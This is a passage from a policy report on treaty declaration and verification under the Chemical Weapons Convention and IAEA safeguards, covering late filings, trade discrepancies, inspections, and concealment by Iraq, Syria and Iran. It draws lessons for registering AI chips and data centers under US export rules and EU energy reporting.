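Of the 21 late states, ten filed within 30 days of the deadline, and Belgium, Iraq and Latvia were one day late. But Indonesia filed in August and Turkmenistan in November. Kuwait's declaration for 2024, which covered Schedule 2 activity, arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. Tonga, which joined the treaty in 2003, had still not submitted its initial industry declaration by the end of May 2025.

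States are more often on time with forecasts. For 2026, 21 of 24 states filed their Schedule 1 forecasts on time, and 35 of 37 states with Schedule 2 or 3 plants to declare filed those forecasts on time. These groups are smaller, and most of their members have an established chemical industry and an office used to filing declarations.

In a November 2007 decision, the OPCW's Executive Council asked all members to meet the deadlines and to warn the Technical Secretariat early if they expected difficulties. The Secretariat now sends reminders, publishes the names and filing dates of the states that have filed, and contacts some of those that have stopped filing. Three states gave a warning before the 2026 deadline: Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore. All three had also been late the year before.

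According to the OPCW, the share of declarations that arrive on time has risen since 2020, when the pandemic began, but the figures for 2023 and 2024 suggest that the improvement has stalled. It is hard to say how much the 2007 decision helped, because the OPCW also released its first declaration software a year later and has trained many national officials since.

### Twelve tonnes out, seven tonnes in

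Suppose state X declares that it exported 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor to state Y, and Y declares that it imported 7 tonnes from X. The 5-tonne difference exceeds the chemical's 1-tonne threshold, so it counts as a transfer discrepancy and the Secretariat writes to both governments. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the threshold is 30 tonnes, so the Secretariat would not raise the same difference.

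The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes the usual causes. Several of them could explain the missing 5 tonnes:

| Cause | What may have happened | Does a state have to amend its declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end shipping | 5 tonnes left X in December and reached Y in January | no |
| Reporting thresholds | six small importers in Y brought in 5 tonnes between them, and none had to report | no |
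| Different rules on mixtures | X counted 5 tonnes in weak mixtures that Y was allowed to ignore | no |
| Wrong weight for a mixture | X declared 12 tonnes of a mixture that contained 7 tonnes of the chemical | yes |
| Transit or re-export | 5 tonnes only passed through Y on the way to a third country | usually |
| Drafting error | someone in Y typed 7 instead of 12 | yes |

Drafting errors are among the most common causes of problems with declarations. Officials confuse kilograms with tonnes, or enter litres instead of a weight. The figure "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others.

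The OPCW is surprisingly lenient when national totals leave out small importers. The 2002 decision on national totals requires Y, from the earlier worked example, to count all of its importers together. But if Y attributes a shortfall to its reporting threshold for individual companies, the guidance does not require it to amend the declaration. The low figure can then stay in the declaration, even though the OPCW knows why it is too low.

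The guidance is stricter about mixtures. A state may count weaker mixtures than the OPCW requires, but if it leaves out mixtures it must count, the guidance treats the omission as an error that the state must correct. By that standard, US figures that leave out a 60% mixture of a Schedule 3 chemical are wrong, even though the exporter has followed US law.

One misunderstanding can produce several discrepancies. A shipment that crosses the border at New Year can cause a discrepancy in both years. In another of the OPCW's examples, an exporting state declares 58 tonnes of a mixture that has its own registry number, while the importing state declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The two governments agree on the total, but the OPCW's system records three discrepancies.

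When a government receives a letter, it checks its records and picks a cause from a list on the reply form. Some choices also authorize the Secretariat to correct the declaration. The government may also answer that it found no error, and if its partner does the same, the discrepancy remains.

A discrepancy can also disappear from the list before anyone has fully explained it. In one example in the guidance, the exporting state discovers that it had confused two Schedule 3 chemicals. Its correction reduces the gap from 35 tonnes to 15, which is below the threshold, so the OPCW no longer counts it as a discrepancy.

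### How many figures disagree

For 2023, the OPCW counted 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the thresholds, and 567 of them, involving 89 states, showed discrepancies. States declare yearly totals for each partner, so a "transfer" is probably one chemical's trade between two countries over a year and may include many shipments.

The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) cites OPCW figures showing discrepancies in 581 of 817 transfers in 2019, and reports similar rates in earlier years. The OPCW reports that it follows up with the states involved, but does not say how many discrepancies they have resolved. If states are resolving many of them, new ones are appearing about as fast, as one would expect as long as countries count small traders and mixtures differently.

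Trade in Schedule 1 chemicals produces far fewer mismatches. States declared 29 such transfers for 2023, and both the sender and the receiver had notified and declared 28 of them. The treaty requires both governments to notify the OPCW before each shipment, so they have to agree on the details in advance. So few transfers are only weak evidence that this prevents mismatches, and the same procedure would be a heavy burden for bulk chemicals. It might suit exports of advanced AI chips better, since exporters already need licences for many shipments.

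The trade figures also show that some states did not file. According to the declarations for 2023, 124 member states traded in Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 filed a declaration of any kind. At least 22 states therefore traded without filing, and the OPCW knows about their trade only because their partners reported it. Some of them may have traded too little to owe a declaration.

This check does not work for exports to countries outside the treaty, because those countries do not have to declare the imports. Seven member states declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three such countries for 2023.

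### What inspectors find

Trade data covers only chemicals that cross a border, so the OPCW has to send inspectors to check what a plant makes. In the 200 industry inspections of 2024, the inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance. However, 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the state provide more information in its declarations. Three of the sites, as mentioned earlier, should not have been open to inspection.

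Inspectors therefore wanted the state to add to the declaration for more than half of the sites they inspected. The missing information may be minor, so these declarations were not necessarily false. The share may also be different for plants the OPCW has not visited, because it chooses Schedule 2 sites partly by risk and favours some sites over others in other categories.

The OPCW carried out another 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

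| Class | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| OCPFs | 4,441 | 137 | 130 |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 200 |

At the 2025 rate, the OPCW would need about 34 years to visit every OCPF once. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding an error in a Schedule 2 declaration within a few years, but an error in an OCPF declaration could go unnoticed for as long as the plant operates. Only six of the 200 inspections in 2024 included sampling and analysis, so most visits also depend on records, interviews and what the inspectors can see.

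The number of inspections has not fully recovered from the pandemic. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, then about 80 in each of 2020 and 2021. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March 2026 the Director-General warned that travel costs, restrictions in several countries and poor security might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections since 1997, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

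### Weak laws behind weak declarations

Some governments have little power to improve their figures. By the end of July 2025, 130 of the 193 member states had reported all of the minimum laws described earlier, 36 had reported some and 27 had reported none.

Even the 130 states may not be able to collect good industry data. The OPCW designed the minimum set for states without declarable plants. States with such plants need further measures, and 126 states had adopted at least one, including some that have not reported any plants.

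In 2025 the OPCW asked all members for an update on their laws, and 136 replied. If a state did not reply, the OPCW generally kept its previous status, so some of the information may be out of date. Only nine of the 27 states without a reported law replied.

Some governments have also lost track of their own legislation. Several reported less complete laws in 2025 than in earlier years, and a few amended their answers after the OPCW questioned them. The OPCW partly blames poor record-keeping, and governments mention small staffs and frequent turnover. An office that doesn't know which chemical laws its country has will probably also struggle to explain a 5-tonne discrepancy from two years ago.

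The OPCW offers to review draft laws and pairs experienced national authorities with newer ones. In the year to July 2025, ten states discussed or began five new partnerships. The OPCW also brought in four decision makers from one country to learn why they should pass a draft law.

### Nuclear reports

Unlike the OPCW, the IAEA does not publish a list of late filers. It describes each year's results in its Safeguards Implementation Report, but the full report goes only to governments. The public gets the conclusions and a general background section, which are not enough to work out what share of accounting reports arrive late or need correcting.

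The agency describes the weaknesses in general terms in its annual safeguards reports to the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members. It has repeatedly noted that some states have not set up a national safeguards authority. Some existing authorities lack legal powers, staff, technical skill or independence from the operators they supervise. Some do not check operators' accounts well enough to ensure the quality of the data they send to the agency.

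These problems resemble those in chemical declarations, but the IAEA's batch reports and frequent visits give it a better chance of noticing a mistake quickly. A good inspection can still take a lot of the inspectors' time if they have to reconstruct an operator's accounts.

A government can request a review from ISSAS, the IAEA's peer-review service for national nuclear accounting systems (SSACs). A team of experts examines the country's laws, how its authority is organised and how it handles accounting data, then recommends improvements. Because the service is voluntary, a government that neglects its authority or does not want its problems identified can avoid review by not requesting one.

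In 2020 the IAEA also started a larger assistance program called COMPASS, in which it agrees a work plan with each government. The plan can include help with legislation, training, software and equipment. The first seven participants were Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. Their needs differed widely. Rwanda had no nuclear power stations, while Türkiye was building its first.

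Help of this kind is most likely to work where the main problem is a lack of money or expertise. The number of courses or missions is weak evidence of whether it has worked. A better test would be whether participating states later filed fewer late reports and had to make fewer corrections.

### Activities that nobody declared

All of these figures are based on what states declare or what their trading partners report. Suppose a country has ten declarable chemical plants, but its national authority knows of only eight. It declares those eight on time, and OPCW inspectors visit one of them and find no errors. If the other two plants sell only to domestic customers, trade figures won't reveal them either. The country's record would look excellent even though its declaration omits a fifth of its plants.

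The figures would look the same whether the authority had overlooked the two plants or the government was hiding them. The OPCW's statistic that states provided updates for 99.5% of declarable OCPFs in 2024 has the same problem, because it can only cover plants the OPCW already knew about.

If a national authority later finds two plants that its past declarations left out, its corrections will make the country look worse for a while than a country that never searched. Ranking governments by the number of corrections they file, for chemicals or for AI data centers, would give them a reason to stop looking.

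## What can the international body do when the state itself hides something?

The main objection to the two-layer design is that the national authority belongs to the state being verified. A government with a secret weapons programme could therefore decide what the inspectors read.

### A lying company and a lying government

In the earlier example, a chemical plant made 60 tonnes and declared only 40. Suppose the chemical was a Schedule 2 precursor and the company sold the other 20 tonnes to a smuggler. The government has good reason to catch the company, and it can compare the declaration with tax and customs records, search the offices, question employees and prosecute the managers. OPCW inspectors, who may see the plant for a few days once in several years, can do little of this.

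If a ministry ordered the extra 20 tonnes, the authority can tell the company what to declare, and an employee who tells the inspectors the truth risks prison. The two-layer design is good at catching companies that deceive their government, but on its own it offers almost no protection when the government itself is lying to the inspectors.

It can be hard to tell whether the state or a company hid something. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran both runs nuclear plants and deals with the IAEA, so no independent office in Iran checks the operator's information before it is declared. When inspectors find an omission, a government can also blame a company. The state is responsible for its declaration either way, so inspectors can demand a correction without first establishing who lied, though other governments will want to know before they impose sanctions.

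### Iraq's declared uranium was all there

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check that the fuel for Iraq's research reactors was still there, and it always was. Iraqi scientists were also working on enriching uranium with large electromagnets in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and later at a plant in Tarmiya, but Iraq declared none of this work. Routine inspections covered only the agreed points where Iraq kept declared material. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no information about where to look.

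After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded fuel and build a bomb by the following spring. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and correctly reported that none was missing, since Iraq had not yet removed any.

The secret programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991, acting on American intelligence, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the enrichment equipment away from a site near Falluja while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. The Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more and gives inspectors wider access, followed in 1997. A state still has to agree to it, and Iran has not applied it since February 2021.

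### Ten years of questions to Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to check whether the declaration was complete. Because the declaration concerned weapons, the government was reporting on its own plants, not a company's. The team had to put its questions to Syria's national authority, which was part of that same government.

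Each gap the team finds becomes an "outstanding issue", which stays open until the state has explained it. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues and considered seven resolved. At that rate, resolving the other 19 would have taken almost thirty more years. The unresolved issues involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

The questions led Syria to amend its declaration 20 times and add a production facility, four research and development facilities, activities with six more chemical agents, and a substantial amount of munitions.

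Regular access to a site did not always settle an issue. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at the Barzah site of a Syrian government research centre. They were still asking about it in November 2024, during their eleventh round of inspections, and Syria gave them no new technical information.

Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. The next day, the OPCW wrote to the Syrian authorities asking them to declare all relevant sites, and it dealt with interim officials until Syria could create a new national authority. In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, and extensive documents, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) credits the find jointly to the OPCW and the interim authorities.

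Al-Monitor reported that by September the OPCW had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (*Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The Syrian state news agency reported that the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation on 24 November (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

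The find supports the team's long-standing view that the declaration was incomplete. While Assad was in power, the team could show that something was missing but could not find it. The OPCW gained the access it needed after the government changed, having failed to get it through ten years of letters and meetings.

### Iran's undeclared sites

The IAEA's main dispute with Iran before the 2025 war concerned four places that Iran had never declared. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors visited three of them and found particles of processed uranium at each. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives its assessment of all four as of February 2025:

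| Location | What the IAEA thinks happened there | Status of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Iran drilled and processed a disc of uranium metal | closed, partly because Iran had levelled the site |
| Marivan | Iran carried out explosive experiments in preparation for using neutron detectors | closed after Iran gave a possible explanation for the particles |
| Varamin | a pilot plant processed uranium ore from 1999 to 2003 | open |
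| Turquzabad | Iran stored nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both | open, with some containers at an unknown location |

The IAEA closed the first two inquiries without changing its assessment of what Iran had done. Iran benefited from bulldozing the evidence at Lavisan-Shian, because the agency then saw no point in taking samples there.

Iran maintains that it has declared all its nuclear material and activities. In a written reply in 2025, it claimed to have new clues that sabotage or another malicious act had contaminated the sites. The IAEA rejected Iran's explanations as not technically credible. It concluded that the sites belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran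 Is Cause for Concern* points out that the agency found clear violations but no evidence of a current secret programme.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

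### What the IAEA can see in Iran in late 2026

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran ended the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its verification work once more.

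The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its Board, lists 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran and one smaller location. That spring the agency had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports the same limited access in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

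The most serious gap concerns Iran's most highly enriched uranium. When the bombing began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. The stock would contain up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms the agency has used as the amount needed for an explosive device. As of November 2026, nobody outside Iran could say with confidence how much of the stock was left or where all of it was.

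Iran blames the attackers for the disruption, and its ambassador argued that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under military threat, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported.

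This argument has some merit, because a government under attack has reason to fear that information about its surviving sites could help a future attacker. But ten of the facilities closed to inspectors in spring 2026 had not been attacked in June 2025. Iran also reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, yet let inspectors in at the start of June. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

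### Evidence that does not come from the state

Inspectors have several ways to learn about a country without relying on its declarations, but half of those in the table still require the government to give them access.

| Source | Can the state block it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' own measurements | yes, by refusing entry | routine visits cover declared places |
| Environmental samples | yes, by refusing entry or clearing the site | they do not reveal how much material there was |
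| Complementary access under the Additional Protocol | yes, by refusing entry or leaving the protocol | the IAEA needs to know where to go |
| Satellite images | no, though it can build underground | they show little of what happens indoors |
| Other states' trade data | no | it misses smuggling and domestic production |
| Other states' intelligence | no | it may be wrong or selective |

Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth, which a laboratory then checks for particles too small to see. The isotopes in a uranium particle show whether someone has enriched it. Some particles from Turquzabad also contained uranium-236, which forms mainly inside reactors. Cleaning a building rarely removes every particle, so this method can expose work that ended years earlier. An AI data center would leave no comparable trace after its owner removed the chips.

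Complementary access lets the IAEA take such samples at places where the state has declared no nuclear material. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if its inspectors are already on the site. It has had no complementary access in Iran since Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

These sources work best in combination. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran of hiding nuclear material at Turquzabad. From early November, the IAEA saw on commercial satellite images that someone was scraping and landscaping the ground there. It took samples in February 2019 and found the particles. The accusation alone would have proved little, and the images showed only earthworks, but together they gave the inspectors a place to sample and a reason to hurry.

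In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to check the material, but Iran did not arrange a visit. The images added to the agency's concern, but it could not verify the material without access.

Iran objects to the IAEA's use of open sources and intelligence from other governments. The objection has some force, since these governments have their own interests and choose what to share. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents the United States had given it about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. But refusing all outside intelligence would have left the agency as unable to detect hidden nuclear work as it was in Iraq before 1991. It makes more sense to use a tip to decide where to look, and then rely on what inspectors find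 there.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

Under the CWC, any member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any location, declared or not, in that state. The OPCW's staff cannot start one. The Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority of its members.

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) mentions that such an inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification. Those 12 hours are the minimum notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The state then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter, so five days can pass after the notice before they get inside. In the meantime, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site, which makes it harder to remove large equipment but would not stop staff from burning papers. The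 state may also protect sensitive areas unrelated to the treaty.

No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the OPCW confirms that no member did so in 2024. A request amounts to a public accusation. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish, and the accused could respond with a request of its own. Governments with good intelligence may also prefer to keep it secret. The procedure might still deter some cheating, but probably less so after almost thirty years without a known request.

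The IAEA depends less on an accuser because it can ask for access on its own initiative, but it cannot force a state to admit inspectors. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of two waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Is a false declaration better than none?

Defenders of declarations argue that even a false one is useful, because it gives inspectors a specific claim to test. In 1992, for example, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but IAEA samples indicated several operations over several years. Comparing the samples with the declaration showed that the government had lied, whereas the samples alone would have shown only that it had some plutonium.

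In 2003 and 2004, Iran declared how much uranium was in the waste from experiments it had carried out between 1995 and 2000. When it dissolved the waste almost two decades later, the IAEA found less uranium than Iran had declared. Iran corrected its reports, which made the accounts match at the plant that dissolved the waste. But the correction left some of the uranium from the original experiments unaccounted for, and the IAEA could not attribute the gap to measurement error. Iran disputes the calculation. A government that changes one false figure may have to change others to match, and each change gives inspectors another chance to notice an inconsistency.

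A declaration also makes a breach easier to prove. In 2025 the Board did not have to show that Iran was building a bomb, only that it had failed to declare material and activities and had not cooperated fully with the inquiry. In its resolution (IAEA, 2025), the Board contrasted Iran's claim to have declared everything with the agency's findings. If companies reported directly to the IAEA, a government could more easily say that a false statement was the company's. Sending declarations through a national authority therefore makes the state easier to hold responsible, though it does little to help inspectors detect the lie.

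The reply is much weaker for sites that inspectors have never heard of. Iraq's declaration implied that the country had no other nuclear material, and inspectors could have tested this only if someone had told them about Tarmiya. The reply also assumes that proof of a breach leads to action. As Wasil explains, both bodies rely largely on the Security Council and individual governments for enforcement. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. Wasil adds that the OPCW can remove a member, but Article VIII of the CWC forbids this.

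The Board's findings of non-compliance against Iran in 2005 and 2025 were followed by very different outcomes. After the first, the Security Council imposed sanctions, which Wasil credits with starting the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal and its extensive inspections. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes the second as the apparent start of an escalation that culminated in the air strikes. By November 2026 the IAEA knew less about Iran's uranium than it had before the 2025 vote.

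## What do governments already collect about data centers and AI chips?

A compute registry could build on data that the United States already collects to license chip exports and that the European Union collects to monitor data centers' energy use. The table lists the main schemes as of early December 2026. None of them sends company data to any body beyond the European Commission.

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | Threshold | How often |
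|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reports (lapsed in 2025) | cluster owners and AI developers | BIS | 10²⁰ operations per second, or 10²⁶ in one training run | every quarter, as proposed |
| US chip export licences | exporters | BIS | depends on the chip, destination and customer | for each application |
| US-approved data centers abroad (2024 rules) | operators | BIS | any approved site | every six months |
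| EU energy reports | data center operators | a national scheme or the European database | 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment | every year |
| EU AI Act | developers of the largest models | European Commission | 10²⁵ operations in training | once for each model |

### The American cluster reports that lapsed

On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, a group of networked machines that can work on one task. They had to give each cluster's location and total computing power. Developers of the most capable AI models also had to report on their training, security and safety tests.

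BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, but only to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey could therefore have missed a company that owned a cluster and rented it out.

That September, BIS proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) to turn the survey into regular reports. It would have covered clusters with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold was equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for clusters or models.

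Each quarter, a company above a threshold would have emailed BIS about its plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm that it was still below them for seven more quarters, much as American chemical plants keep declaring for two years after they stop making a Schedule 2 chemical.

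BIS expected the reports to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Even if 15 companies reported, each would spend over 300 hours, compared with about five for a typical American chemical declaration. Most of the work would probably have concerned AI models, because the rule listed training, security and safety tests as topics for BIS's questions. It did not list the location or computing power of clusters, although BIS could have added them.

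The rule never took effect. The AI policy database AGORA listed it as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). BIS had not finalised it when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

BIS drew its legal power for the proposal from the Defense Production Act, not from the order itself. The Act lets the president require reports and inspect premises to study whether American industry can support national defense. A later president could use the same power for a compute registry, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. But the Act forbids disclosure of the data unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense, so BIS could not simply forward cluster reports to an international body the way the United States forwards chemical declarations.

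### What BIS learns from chip exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has better information about AI chips that leave the United States than about those that stay. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS guidance confirmed in May that they also need one to send chips to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the companies operate (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

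In January 2026, BIS set conditions for licensing exports of some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the supplier ships to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, adds that applicants must describe how the buyer screens its customers and list the intended remote users in certain countries, including China, Belarus and Cuba.

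These applications contain much of the information a registry would record, such as the buyer, the chips and some of the users. But, as with chemicals, licence figures may overstate what companies ship.

BIS also collects some information from chip factories. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025) tightened factories' checks on new customers and their reporting of sales to customers who might divert chips. The rule is meant to catch suspicious orders, so it does not give BIS a count of all the chips factories make.

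The closest thing to an official chip inventory comes from a programme that BIS created in 2024 for approved data centers abroad. Suppliers can send chips to these sites without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators must send BIS an inventory every six months, showing when chips arrived and who received them. Companies that re-export chips to the sites must report the quantity and value of what they sent, also every six months.

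BIS can therefore compare two companies' records of the same delivery, much as the OPCW compares two governments' trade figures. If a supplier reports sending 5,000 chips and the data center lists 4,600, BIS has reason to ask about the other 400. But the BIS programme covers only operators that have applied for and received approval.

### Customers who rent chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore serve Chinese customers without asking BIS.

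Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data center abroad that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a company's ultimate parent is based there.

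According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is less than a hundredth of the size that would have triggered a cluster report under the 2024 proposal. Data centers that work together over a network count as one.

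An operator that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one if they want to continue. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction to BIS. These reports could become a useful record of American-owned chips in the five countries.

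The rule does not produce a list of the world's data centers. An operator with no customers from embargoed countries may have nothing to report to BIS about its services. An operator that does not know that its customer has a Chinese parent company may not realise that it needs a licence, like a chemical company that has never checked the schedules. BIS tries to reduce this risk by requiring suppliers and data centers to investigate who owns their customers.

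The rule also reverses the usual direction of reporting in the two-layer design. A Malaysian operator may have to tell a bureau in Washington about its customers, while its own government receives no information under the rule. The United States can demand this because the operator wants chips based on American technology. It would have much less influence over a data center that used only Chinese chips.

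### One bureau, but different offices and powers

BIS's work on chemical declarations has little in common with its work on chip exports, although both fall under its stated mission of ensuring "an effective export control and treaty compliance system".

| Task | Office | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical declarations | Treaty Compliance Division | Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act |
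| 2024 proposal on clusters | Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security | Defense Production Act |
| 2026 rule on remote access | Office of Exporter Services, with a technical division for AI and computers | export control law |

For the two computing rules, the table lists the offices that BIS named as contacts. Staff elsewhere in the bureau may have helped, but there is no sign that the three employees who process chemical declarations also work on chips. BIS can seek a warrant for a chemical inspection, but it cannot use that power to enter a data center. If Congress put BIS in charge of a compute registry, the chemical staff could offer advice on confidentiality and on escorting foreign inspectors, but the registry would need its own law and many more staff.

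BIS does not always control its own rules either. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. Stan (2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this before, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Companies and foreign governments that shared data with a registry at BIS would therefore have to consider who else in Washington might decide how to use that data.

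### Europe's energy reports already use two layers

The European Union's data center reporting scheme is the closest existing equivalent to a two-layer compute registry, although its purpose is to save energy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report on every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024. Since 2025, reports covering the previous calendar year have been due on 15 May.

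Data center operators report to a European database, either directly or through a national reporting scheme if their member state has set one up. Germany, for example, has its own register of data centers. CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres* (2024) reports that the German government postponed its first deadline by three months because the European rules were late. At the time, it was unclear whether German operators would have to file twice.

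In August 2024, most EU member states had not yet written the underlying directive into national law, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). Data center operators in those states still had to report, because the Commission's regulation, unlike the CWC, binds companies without a national law.

But the regulation contains no penalties of its own, so enforcement still depends on national governments. They also have a role in the database. The *FAQ on European database on data centres* (2024) describes a coordinator for each member state, who oversees that country's reporting, and one for the Commission.

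Each report names the data center's owner and operator and gives its municipality, installed power, energy and water use, data traffic and server capacity. Each government can see the reports from its own territory, and the Commission can see all of them. The public sees only totals and averages. France, for example, does not receive the details of German data centers, so governments share less with each other under this scheme than under the CWC.

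The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to cover any large AI site. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts would power around 400 chips. But operators do not have to report how many AI chips a site has or which models they are. EUDCA, the European data center industry's association, points out that data on computing equipment is compulsory only for equipment installed after the regulation took effect in June 2024.

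The Commission also may not know who owns the chips in a colocation data center, where customers rent space and install their own machines. The building's operator files the report, and it may collect the figures from these customers anonymously.

### How complete are the European reports?

The best evidence comes from *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU*, a 2025 study for the Commission by AIT, Borderstep and EY. In its example for Germany, 335 of 529 data centers (63%) had reported.

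That figure is not a reliable compliance rate. The total of 529 comes from a commercial directory, which may include sites too small to have to report and miss private ones that do not advertise. The breakdown by type is also incomplete, because it covers all 529 data centers in the directory but only 230 of the 335 that reported.

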